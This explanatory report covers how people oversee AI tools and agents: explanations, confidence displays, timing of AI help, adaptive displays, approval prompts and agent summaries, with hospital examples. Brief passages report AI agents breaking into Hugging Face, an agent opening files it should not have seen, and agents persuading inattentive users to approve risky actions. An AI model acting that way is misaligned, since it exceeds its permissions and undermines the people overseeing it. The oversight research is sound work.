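People who are more confident in a model do not always follow it more closely. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, participants with the clear two-fact model rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than participants with the eight-fact black box, but the two groups followed their models equally closely. In the second experiment, confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. If a hospital asks radiologists how well they understand the tool, it therefore learns little about how they will treat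 a wrong flag.

### People count the same evidence twice

Suppose a kind of bright spot is four times as common on scans with a bleed as on scans without one. If the radiologist puts the chance of a bleed at 10% before she sees the spot, she should raise it to 31% when she sees it. The tool then flags the scan because of the same spot. If she treats the flag as new evidence of equal strength, she will raise her estimate to 64%, although she has learned nothing new. An explanation that lists the spot's brightness, shape and position as three separate reasons could inflate her estimate further.

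Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of this mistake. A worker reaches a conclusion by adding up two bodies of evidence:

conclusion = (weight on own evidence × own evidence) + (weight on AI's evidence × AI's evidence)

The right weights depend on how much of the AI's evidence the worker already has. A worker who ignores this overlap gives the shared evidence too much weight.

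Suppose a worker is right 84% of the time alone and fully trusts an AI that is right 76% of the time. According to the model, she will be right 89% of the time with the AI's help if none of their evidence overlaps. If she already has all of the AI's evidence and doesn't realise it, she will count that evidence twice and be right only 83% of the time, slightly less often than without help. When more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, a more capable AI can make her less accurate, because it gives her more evidence to count twice.

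Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data on 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two language models from 2024. The AI's help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. The workers clearly trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The theory behind double counting is sound, but this dataset gives it little direct support because there was too little overlap in the data to estimate well whether workers counted evidence twice. The model also implies that some distrust can be useful, since double counting does less harm when a worker discounts the AI's evidence.

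### The information-bottleneck account

Sanneman and colleagues propose a way to calculate how much detail an explanation should contain. They use the information bottleneck, a method from information theory that looks for the explanation with the highest value of

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

The terms mean the following:

- **X** is the full set of details that an explanation could include.
- **Y** is what the person needs to predict.
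- **Z** is the explanation, which sorts the details into a smaller number of groups.
- **I(Y;Z)** is the explanation's informativeness, the number of bits it conveys about Y. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.
- **I(X;Z)** is the explanation's complexity, the number of bits it conveys about X.
- **β** is the penalty for each bit of complexity.

Suppose a hospital has eight scanners and uses them equally often. The CT tool is reliable on four of them and unreliable on the other four, and the radiologist needs to know which kind she is using. An explanation that treats each scanner separately has a complexity of three bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to pick out one scanner from eight. An explanation that sorts the scanners into "reliable" and "unreliable" has a complexity of one bit. Both give her the one bit she needs. If β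 is 0.2, the long explanation scores 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 and the short one scores 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so she should get the short one. An engineer who has to repair individual scanners needs to predict something different, so Y changes and the long explanation may score higher.

Sanneman and colleagues ran two online experiments, each with 45 participants after exclusions, to test whether these quantities match what people experience. In one, participants had to learn how many points each square of a five-by-five grid was worth from a heatmap that grouped the squares into one to eight regions. They then ranked features of the grid by value, drew the best route across it and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The other experiment used colours instead of squares.

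The researchers measured an explanation's distortion instead of its informativeness. Distortion is the average squared error that remains when someone uses the explanation to predict the points as well as possible. On a grid with randomly placed values, more distortion went with worse understanding, with correlations of −0.83 for the ranking and −0.68 for the route (−1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none). More complex explanations went with higher workload, with a correlation of 0.53.

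The correlation between complexity and workload was weaker elsewhere. It was 0.23 on a grid whose values changed gradually from square to square, and 0.24 and 0.18 in the two versions of the colour task. None of these correlations was statistically significant, though complexity had a significant effect once the researchers combined the data within each experiment. In the colour task, distortion had no reliable effect on how well people planned a route.

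The study therefore supports the link between distortion and understanding better than it supports the link between complexity and workload. The participants were also learning how to score points, with no time limit and no AI errors to catch. The method also requires someone to know the truth that the explanation summarises. For example, the hospital can sort its scanners into two groups only after measuring the tool's error rate on each one.

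### A "transparency paradox" without participants

In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) make the stronger claim that a moderate amount of information produces the best decisions, while a large amount wears people down until they disengage. Their own evidence for this comes entirely from equations and computer simulations.

The central quantity is autonomy, a person's sense of control over their decisions. It grows or shrinks at an average rate of

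μ(I) = 0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

where I is the amount of information on a scale from 0 to 5. The rate is positive when there is little information and turns negative at about 1.5. Random fluctuations push autonomy up and down around this trend, and a simulated user whose autonomy falls to a set limit disengages.

Margondai and Mouloua compared three ways to provide information:

| Policy | Simulated users who disengaged | Average decision quality |
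|---|---|---|
| No information | 10% | 4.1 |
| As much as possible | 96% | 6.4 |
| Adjusted to the user's current state | 47% | 7.8 |

These results depend on what Margondai and Mouloua assumed. In their formula for decision quality, quality rises and then falls as information increases, and in their formula for autonomy, added information always lowers autonomy. They set the numbers in the autonomy formula to reproduce a pattern they attribute to earlier experiments. They describe the results of their 5,000 simulations per condition as confirming the theory's predictions, but the simulations only confirm that the program follows the equations.

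The theory makes testable predictions, for example that people will disengage after about 25 minutes of high transparency. Margondai and Mouloua say that an experiment with human participants is under way. Until its results are available, a hospital has no reason to build a display around the 25-minute figure.

### Experiments in which more information helped

Much of the evidence for transparency comes from research on people who supervise robots and other automated agents. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a model called situation awareness-based agent transparency. They built it on engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Under the model, an agent should supply information for each level. The examples in the table are illustrative.

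| Level | What the agent should show | Example from an agent that plans routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing and trying to achieve | It proposes to move the convoy to the northern road |
| 2 | Why | There are reports of an ambush on the southern road |
| 3 | What it expects next, and how sure it is | The convoy will probably arrive ten minutes late |

Mercado and colleagues tested this model in 2016 with participants who directed a group of unmanned vehicles. An agent recommended plans for each mission, but it was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intentions. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency. They performed better as transparency increased, and their workload and response time did not increase.

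In the same year, Wright and colleagues found that showing people too much of an agent's reasoning could make them perform worse. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and communicating with command. An agent suggested routes and was right about two-thirds of the time. Participants who saw some of its reasoning performed better, and were less likely to accept bad suggestions, than those who saw none. Participants who saw more of its reasoning performed worse than those who saw only some. This result fits Margondai and Mouloua's prediction that people perform best with a moderate amount of information, but one experiment with three amounts cannot show where the best amount lies for other tasks.

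A 2024 systematic review of such research by Van de Merwe and colleagues covered 17 controlled experiments relevant to safety-critical work. When people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents, more transparency tended to improve their situation awareness and performance without adding to their workload. The reviewers did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored an agent. Results also varied with the task, the type of agent and how fully the designers had built the information into the main display.

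Explanations have also helped experts who inspect images. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran separate experiments with factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a heatmap. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists. The radiology experiment is close to the CT case, and it is direct evidence against a general rule that radiologists should see less.

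A committee that Endsley chaired likewise considers understanding essential. Its report for the US Air Force, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), lists four conditions that people must meet before a team of people and AI can outperform either alone. One is being able to understand and predict what the AI system does. The experiments on apartment prices are consistent with this. They show that people can meet this condition and still miss an error.

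### What the pooled experiments show

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence values made a significant difference to these results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, had proposed that confidence values and performance figures might help users more than explanations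 do. The pooled data do not support this for confidence values.

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations rarely matter, or that they help in some experiments and harm in others. The results varied greatly between experiments, so the second is possible. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that an explanation's effect depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

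Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study in which people used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and reached 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the AI. People who are good at a task may also be better at telling when the AI is wrong.

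Most of these experiments used AI systems that predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

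This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI provided an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, this is the largest collection of evidence on generative AI, and it favours explanations.

### Why the results disagree

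Part of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. Suppose the CT tool is right about 90 of 100 scans. Without explanations, the radiologist accepts 80 of the 90 correct outputs and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so she is right about 86 scans. With explanations, she accepts 88 correct outputs but rejects only 3 wrong ones, so she is right about 91. Her accuracy improves by five percentage points, but she catches half as many of the tool's errors.

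If explanations mainly persuade people to follow the AI, they will raise average accuracy whenever the AI is better than the person. That could account for the 2026 result on explanations even if people got no better at spotting errors. But persuasion cannot be the only cause, because participants in Mercado and colleagues' study performed better even though the agent was often wrong. A hospital that wants its radiologist to catch an AI tool's errors should look for studies that separately report how people performed when the AI was wrong.

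Whether information helps also depends on the task. A heatmap on an X-ray shows a radiologist where to look, so she can judge the spot herself. The price per bathroom gave participants nothing to check against the apartment in front of them. Information seems most useful when it makes an output quicker to verify. This would also explain why Zhang and colleagues found a benefit only for decisions people could easily make themselves.

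Expertise probably helps people verify an output, but the evidence is mixed. Senoner and colleagues studied people who did the work for a living, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited laypeople. In the 2026 analysis, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, but the 2024 analysis found no such difference. In Cecil and colleagues' research, explanations did not protect personnel staff from wrong advice. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes research led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on AI that helps diagnose skin disease. In that research, both the benefits and the risks of explanations varied with the user's expertise.

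The **reliability of the AI** differs greatly between experiments. The agents that Mercado and Wright tested were wrong about a third of the time, so participants had good reason to read the explanations closely. A CT tool that is wrong on one scan in fifty gives a radiologist much less practice at finding errors, and after a long run of correct flags she may only glance at the explanation. The apartment experiments are closer to the radiologist's situation, because participants saw the unusual apartments only after a series of ordinary ones.

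**Time pressure** is the hardest factor to assess because many participants could work at their own pace. Those who guided Wright's convoy had other duties, and they did worse with the most information. Mercado's participants also had several vehicles to direct, but the extra information did not slow them down. Neither experiment shows how someone with forty seconds per scan would perform. If the hospital allows only that long, it should time its radiologists with each version of the display before adding anything to the screen.

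## Choosing what to show, when and in what form

Forty seconds per scan leaves the radiologist time for some extra information, provided the hospital chooses carefully which facts to show, whether she sees them before or after forming her own view, and how far to condense them. The hospital also has to decide whether the facts stay on the screen or appear only when she clicks, and whether the display changes when she is busy. Any of these choices can save her attention, but each has its own drawbacks.

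### Which facts to show

The main options for what to show overseers are the AI's confidence, its known weaknesses and its reasons. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two in an experiment with 272 online participants. Each participant read a table of facts about a person, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, participants judged 40 more and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

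| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
| The suggestion, after a note that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The suggestion and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The suggestion, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the groups in the last two rows did significantly better than people without an AI. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 80%, and the best group beat that by about one answer in 40. The note about 80% accuracy raised the odds of people following the AI by about 30%, but did not significantly improve their scores.

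Behzad and colleagues estimated the AI's accuracy on similar people by training a decision tree to predict where the AI would go wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about the relevant group. The researchers considered showing participants the tree itself, but it had 517 nodes and they expected it to overwhelm people. The single accuracy figure did about as well as plain confidence, but it takes more work to produce because someone has to collect the AI's past errors and train a second model on them.

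Both kinds of information can mislead people when they make an AI's error look safe. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that the display signalled doubt about four of them and made the other four look safer than they were. Compared with people who saw only the suggestion, participants who saw the AI's confidence had about 40% lower odds of following an error when the display signalled doubt, but 2.8 times the odds when the AI was overconfident. For participants who saw the AI's accuracy on similar people, the odds were 45% lower and 1.9 times as high, respectively.

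Across all eight errors, neither group followed the AI significantly less often than people who saw only the suggestion. The extra information mainly led them to accept more of the AI's correct suggestions, which helps joint performance but does little for an overseer who has to catch errors. The researchers chose to split the errors evenly between doubtful and overconfident ones, and a real tool's mix may be better or worse. Before a hospital displays a haemorrhage probability, it should check how many of the tool's past errors came with high confidence.

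Knowing an AI's weaknesses can also help overseers decide what to check. In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Some worked out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and used them to search for points it had awarded unjustly, while others concentrated on borderline grades. They found both approaches more satisfying than checking everything. The workshops didn't measure whether these participants caught more errors. An overseer who searches only where the AI used to be weak will miss new kinds of error, so she should still check some cases at random.

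If the hospital also shows reasons, they should probably be about the scan the radiologist is reading. A 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image itself than with explanations based on typical examples. As described earlier, though, a reason that fits the image can make a wrong flag more convincing.

### Before or after the person's own judgment

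A radiologist who has already read the scan can compare the AI's flag with her own opinion. If she sees the flag first, she may look only for evidence that supports it. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested both orders with eight professionals who score sleep recordings. The professionals marked arousals, brief interruptions of sleep that doctors count to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

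Each scorer worked on four recordings, each containing about three hours of sleep. For two, the AI's suggestions were visible from the start. For the other two, the scorer marked the recording alone and then revised it with the AI's suggestions. In each pair, one recording came with explanations, including the AI's confidence over time and plots of the signals that had influenced the AI.

Doctors mostly use the total number of arousals. Timing affected the accuracy of this count, but explanations had no significant effect on it. Scorers tended to count fewer arousals than the original clinical annotations recorded, but the shortfall was about 24 percentage points smaller when help came second. With explanations, the count's median accuracy was about 86% when help came second and 74% when it came first. For individual arousals, explanations improved scorers' results, measured relative to the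 AI's own, by about 18% on average and 30% when help came second. Timing alone had no significant effect on that measure.

These results support a later check less strongly than they appear to. The AI had learned from annotations of the same kind, so scorers could match them better just by agreeing with the AI. Kraft and colleagues also compared the later-check results with a consensus they built from the experts' unaided work. The scorers averaged 0.57 both with and without the AI on a score that combines the share of arousals found with the share of marks that were correct. With the AI, they found more of the arousals (84% instead of 69%), but a smaller share of their marks was correct (44% instead of 51%). They added many of the AI's suggestions and rarely deleted anything, so the second look did little to correct false alarms.

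Another difficulty is that each condition used a different patient's recording. Kraft and colleagues picked recordings on which the AI performed similarly, but some of the difference between conditions may still come from the patients. The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, which makes any standard of correctness uncertain.

Sessions took longer when the AI's help came as a later check. The median was 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without, compared with 36 and 18 when help was available from the start. The protocol required scorers to engage with the explanations, so practised users would probably be faster. Six of the eight scorers preferred to have help from the start. One of them, working without explanations, looked only at the places the AI had marked and finished in five minutes. That scorer got the best count of anyone in that condition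 because the AI happened to do well on that recording, but someone who works this way cannot find an arousal the AI missed.

The head-CT tool creates a further problem because it moves worrying scans up the worklist. Before the radiologist opens a scan, she can tell from its position that it was flagged. The hospital can't hide the order without losing the benefit of early treatment, but it could withhold the heatmap and probability until she has entered a first impression. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think, as entering an impression does. On a busy shift, the hospital might require a first impression for only a sample of scans.

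### How far to condense the information, and in what form

Kraft and colleagues let scorers choose between brief, medium and detailed explanations. Six preferred medium, two detailed and none brief. But scorers may not be the best judges of what helps. The one who said the AI marked 95% of arousals correctly was the least accurate of the eight when measured against the expert consensus.

The right amount of feedback seems to depend on the task. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people shared control of a robot that had to infer their goal. Every form of feedback about the inferred goal improved performance. Sparse visual feedback significantly increased trust in an ambiguous sorting task, while richer feedback appeared to increase it in simpler settings. Participants rated visual feedback above spoken feedback, and detailed speech had an especially negative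 effect. One likely reason is that people can skim a picture but have to wait for a spoken sentence to end. A short sound might still suit a radiologist who is looking at a scan, as long as the details appear on the screen.

Condensing also hides variation. Suppose the safety officer's weekly summary shows that the tool misses 5% of bleeds. That could mean 5% on every scanner, or 3% on nine scanners and 23% on the tenth, if each scans the same number of patients with bleeds. She would have reason to act only in the second case, and urgently. Whoever designs the summary has to guess which differences will matter, so the summary should show the worst scanner's miss rate next to the average and let her open the figures for every scanner.

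The engineer Jens Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy is one way to organise these levels. It describes a system from its purpose at the top, through its functions, to its physical parts at the bottom. For the safety officer, the top level might be whether patients with bleeds are getting treatment in time. The next level down would be the tool's miss rate on each scanner, followed by the individual scans and settings. She can move down to find a cause and back up to judge whether it matters. However, someone must build and maintain the links between levels, and if a link is wrong, she will look at the wrong cause.

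### Always on the screen or on demand

The hospital can keep the flag visible and put the explanation behind a click. If the radiologist opens the explanation for 30 of her 300 scans, she spends five minutes of her shift on explanations instead of 50.

But she has to suspect an error before she asks for details. Suppose the tool is wrong about six of the 300 scans. If she opens 30 explanations at random, she will see the explanation for fewer than one of those errors on average. She will do better if she suspects the right scans, but she has no reason to click when the tool is confident and its error is plausible. If the details never change her mind for a few weeks, she may stop opening them.

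A hospital can open the details automatically when they are most likely to matter, such as when the radiologist's first impression differs from the flag or the scan is blurred. It should also log how often people open them. If nobody does, the hospital can't count the explanation as a safeguard. Someone still has to ask people whether the feature is useless or they are too busy for it, because the log doesn't record their reasons. A warning that the tool never received the scan should always be visible, because nobody will click to check for a fault they have no reason to expect.

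### Fixed or adapted to the person

A display detailed enough for a quiet afternoon may be too much at 3 a.m. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to adjust the display automatically. Its model treats a person's trust and workload as hidden states, each either low or high, and estimates them from whether the person accepts a recommendation and how long she takes to respond. After each response, it updates the estimates and picks a level of transparency for the next recommendation.

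As an invented example, suppose people with high trust accept 90% of recommendations, people with low trust accept 50%, and the system starts by giving each level of trust a probability of 50%. If the person rejects a recommendation, the probability that her trust is high falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. A slow response similarly raises the estimated probability of high workload. The full model also allows trust to change over time and accounts for whether the last recommendation was right.

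To fit the model, Akash and colleagues had participants search simulated buildings with advice from a robot. Each search took seven seconds in heavy armour and three in light armour, but light armour added a 20-second penalty if gunmen were inside. Light armour was therefore faster on average only if the chance of gunmen was below 20%. At the lowest level of transparency, the robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended an armour. At the middle level, it also showed a bar indicating how much danger it had sensed. The researchers then tested three policies for adapting the display against one that did not adapt, and concluded that adapting it can optimise the team's performance.

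The model assumes that trust affects only acceptance and workload affects only response time. These assumptions could produce wrong estimates in a hospital. The model would infer low trust when a radiologist correctly rejected three bad flags, and high workload when she took longer over a difficult scan. If the system then showed her less, it would remove information when she needed it most. A system that adapts to increase acceptance could also make overreliance worse.

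Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating workload from the surroundings instead. Their example is a submarine technician who monitors cybersecurity alerts alongside combat systems. The submarine already records its depth, its manoeuvres and the number of nearby vessels. Under the proposed rules, more than 15 tracked contacts or at least three manoeuvres in an hour would count as high workload. The system would then handle more of the low-value alerts itself and show the technician individual risky steps from the AI's reasoning rather than the whole chain.

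A separate estimate tracks how likely a real attack is, since showing the crew less information would be dangerous if they were busy while the submarine was exposed. A hospital could do something similar by counting unread scans and staff on duty. On a busy night it would hold back routine notices but still show every warning about a tool whose software had changed that day.

Conklin and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and they describe its central claim, that the surroundings predict how well people review, as a hypothesis. They also warn that the proposal could train people to rubber-stamp whatever still reaches them. They therefore require a log of everything the system handled without showing it to anyone, and regular samples that a person has to review anyway. Those reviews take up some of the time the system saved.

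Letting the radiologist adjust the display would remove the need to guess her state of mind, but it would give her another task. When Kraft and colleagues asked whether users should be able to adjust how readily the AI flagged an arousal, six of the eight scorers said no. A hospital could instead offer two or three tested settings, such as one for training and one for routine work.

### When nobody can read the whole record

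AI agents make these choices harder because they can take hundreds of steps in one task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds per item, one person would need nearly five 40-hour weeks to look through them.

Most agents work on a much smaller scale. Suppose the hospital uses one to arrange follow-up scans. In a morning it takes 200 actions: 150 look up records and available appointments, 40 edit drafts in its own folder, and 10 book appointments or send letters. The clerk who oversees it also has other work.

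*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common points for a human check. The agent can wait for approval before an action, a person can review the result afterwards, or the agent can work alone until a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data or low confidence. Approval can prevent a mistaken letter but delays every correct one. Review afterwards causes less delay but comes too late for a letter already sent. Warning signs, if they work, require the least attention from the clerk, but the clerk won't hear about a mistake that triggers none of them.

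### Approval prompts

A clerk who is prompted before every action can intervene each time, but has less reason to think about each prompt. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls the resulting habit of clicking "approve" by reflex "approval fatigue". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how coding agents ask for permission. Google's Gemini CLI has a restricted mode that prompts on every action. OpenAI's Codex lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and prompts only when an action would cross its boundary. Cognition's Devin asks the user to review a plan and later the finished code.

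For the hospital's agent, the choice could look like this, if each prompt for a single action deserves 15 seconds of attention:

| When the agent asks | Prompts | Reading time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 200 | 50 minutes | The clerk starts to approve by reflex |
| Before every change | 50 | 12.5 minutes | Most prompts still concern harmless drafts |
| Before actions outside its own folder, except look-ups | 10 | 2.5 minutes | Errors inside the folder go unnoticed until later |
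| Once, for the whole plan | 1 | A few minutes | The clerk approves before knowing the details, and the agent may depart from the plan |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose default is close to the third row. Its agents can read logs and documentation without asking, and can change files in the user's own project. Submitting a workflow, which starts the computation, always requires approval at this setting, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The hospital could treat letters to patients the same way, so that a clerk tired of prompts about drafts could turn them off without turning off prompts about letters.

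Someone has to decide which actions need approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests judging actions by whether they can be undone, whom they affect, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, what they cost and whether the agent has done them before. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends applying rules that first block the most dangerous actions, then allow the low-risk ones, and finally send the rest to a person. The hospital might forbid the agent to delete a patient record, let it read the appointment calendar, and have the clerk approve every letter.

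Such rules can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that reading files generally needs no approval, but in the Medicare case an agent opened files it should not have seen. The hospital should therefore limit which records its agent can open. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) warns that an agent may struggle to tell which of its actions are consequential, and that an agent with goals contrary to the user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Fixed rules outside the agent's control are safer than relying on the agent to decide when to ask for approval.

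The value of a prompt also depends on whether the person still reads it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the choice as a balance between the cost of interrupting someone and the risk of letting the agent act alone. In rough terms, a prompt is worthwhile if

chance of an error × harm from the error × chance that the person catches it > cost of the interruption

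Suppose 1% of bookings are wrong and each wrong one takes an hour to sort out. If the clerk catches 80% of them when prompted, a prompt saves about 29 seconds on average, more than the 15 seconds it takes to read. If she clicks through out of habit and catches only 20%, it saves about seven seconds and is no longer worth the interruption. Adding prompts can encourage this habit and so make the existing ones less valuable. When an error could injure a patient, the harm is so much greater that a prompt may be justified even if the clerk catches few errors, but it would be better to restore her attention by removing trivial prompts.

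The prompt should also give the clerk enough information to judge the action. She can't judge "Run batch 14?", but "Send appointment letters to 40 patients, 3 of whom have no confirmed address?" shows what the action affects and where it might go wrong. She should be able to correct the action as well as approve or reject it, since a yes-or-no choice encourages her to accept a letter that is nearly right.

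A log of approvals can show whether the clerk still reads the letters she approves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval times, edit rates and rejection rates among the evidence that approval works. If a letter takes 20 seconds to read and the clerk approves most letters in two seconds, the agent is in practice acting alone, whatever the hospital's policy. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it could also mean the agent makes few mistakes.

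### Summaries of what an agent has done

Between approvals, the clerk needs a way to follow the work without reading the log. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* recommends summarising four things, which for the hospital's agent might be:

- **Goal:** arrange follow-up scans for the 60 patients discharged this week.
- **Current state:** 42 booked, 15 waiting for a free appointment, 3 stopped because of missing data.
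- **Recent actions:** moved two appointments after scanner 3 went out of service.
- **Pending decisions:** whether to offer one patient an earlier appointment at another hospital.

Such a summary takes perhaps 30 seconds to read, so reading one for each of 1,200 agents would take ten hours. Anyone who oversees a large group therefore needs a summary of the group and a ranking of the agents that most need attention. But each added layer of summary is another chance for an error to go unnoticed.

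If the agent writes the summary, it can leave out the same things as its visible reasoning, including mistakes it has not recognised. The hospital can reduce this risk by having ordinary software compile the counts from the booking system and link each line to the entries behind it. This works for the number of appointments, but for questions such as why the agent moved them, the clerk has to rely on the agent's account or check the case herself.

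Overseers need different summaries at different stages of the work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervision to people who oversee coding agents. The supervisor plans the work, instructs the system, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. After an intervention, she may give new instructions at once or change the plan based on what she has learned. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise separate steering an agent from monitoring it in real time and auditing it afterwards.

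The four lines above suit monitoring. If the clerk has to take over, she also needs to know which letters have already gone out, which bookings are half finished and whether the agent has really stopped. To plan the next month's work, she would want to know which kinds of booking went wrong most often. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover and how long they take to be competently in control. If a clerk responds within ten seconds but needs 20 minutes to find the half-finished bookings, the alert was prompt but the summary was poor.

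## Making sure overseers understand their role

A clerk who has an excellent summary of what her AI agent did that morning, and understands the system, may still let a wrong letter go out if she believes a colleague checks the letters. An organisation has to teach overseers their role separately, because they can't learn it from a confidence value or a log of the agent's actions.

### What an overseer has to know about the job

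For the radiologist who works with the CT tool, the job comes down to four questions. The answers here are illustrative.

| Question | Correct answer | What could happen if she gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What must I catch? | Wrong flags, and bleeds the tool missed | She looks closely only at flagged scans |
| What may I override? | Any flag and the reading order, without asking; only the clinical lead can suspend the tool | She phones a senior colleague about every doubtful flag |
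| Who else is watching? | A senior radiologist audits a sample each month; nobody re-reads tonight's scans | She passes a doubtful scan because she expects a second look |
| What is the AI doing now? | Sorting the worklist and flagging bleeds, except on scanner 3 | She takes a missing flag from scanner 3 as reassurance |

These answers would fit on a card, but technical material can easily crowd them out. If a vendor spends 110 minutes of a two-hour introduction on the neural network and its test results, the radiologist may remember how the tool works and forget that nobody re-reads her scans. Some technical facts, such as the tool's weakness on blurred scans, do help define the job.

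### When the AI's share of the work changes

A hospital can sometimes improve joint performance by changing what the tool does from hour to hour. Suppose that on busy nights it lets the tool clear 40 routine scans without the radiologist reading them. She then has more time for the rest, which prevents one missed bleed every five nights, even after counting the bleeds that the tool wrongly clears.

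One night the tool is down for an update and she doesn't notice. Nobody reads 40 scans, and if one in ten contains a bleed, four bleeds go unread. If this happens on one busy night in 20, the hospital loses as many bleeds as it gains from the arrangement. (These numbers are invented.)

Pilots call this problem mode confusion, which means believing the automation is in one mode when it is in another. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The most widely accepted explanation is that the crew wanted to descend at 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated their entry as 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast. Airbus later changed the display to make the two settings look less alike.

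The display had shown the mode all along, but pilots often overlook such indicators. In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots as they flew a one-hour scenario in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots frequently failed to check a mode they had selected or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the indicator but didn't work out what the new mode meant for the aircraft.

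Drivers can also change modes without meaning to. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta describe switching the automation off by accident. One found this hard to avoid while showing the car that their hands were on the wheel. Responding to a check on the driver's attention could therefore return control to the driver unintentionally. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how often this happens.

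The radiologist has less to keep track of when the division of work is fixed. If the tool only ever sorts the worklist, for example, she knows that she must read every scan. But she then spends time on scans that the tool could safely have cleared. As a compromise, the hospital could change the tool's duties only at shift handovers, and have the outgoing radiologist say aloud what the tool is currently doing.

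### Drivers who saw an obstacle and hit it

Even people with a fixed role and clear instructions can misunderstand what they have to do. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of the experiments, 76 drivers supervised a car that appeared to drive itself. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened to them in more detail.

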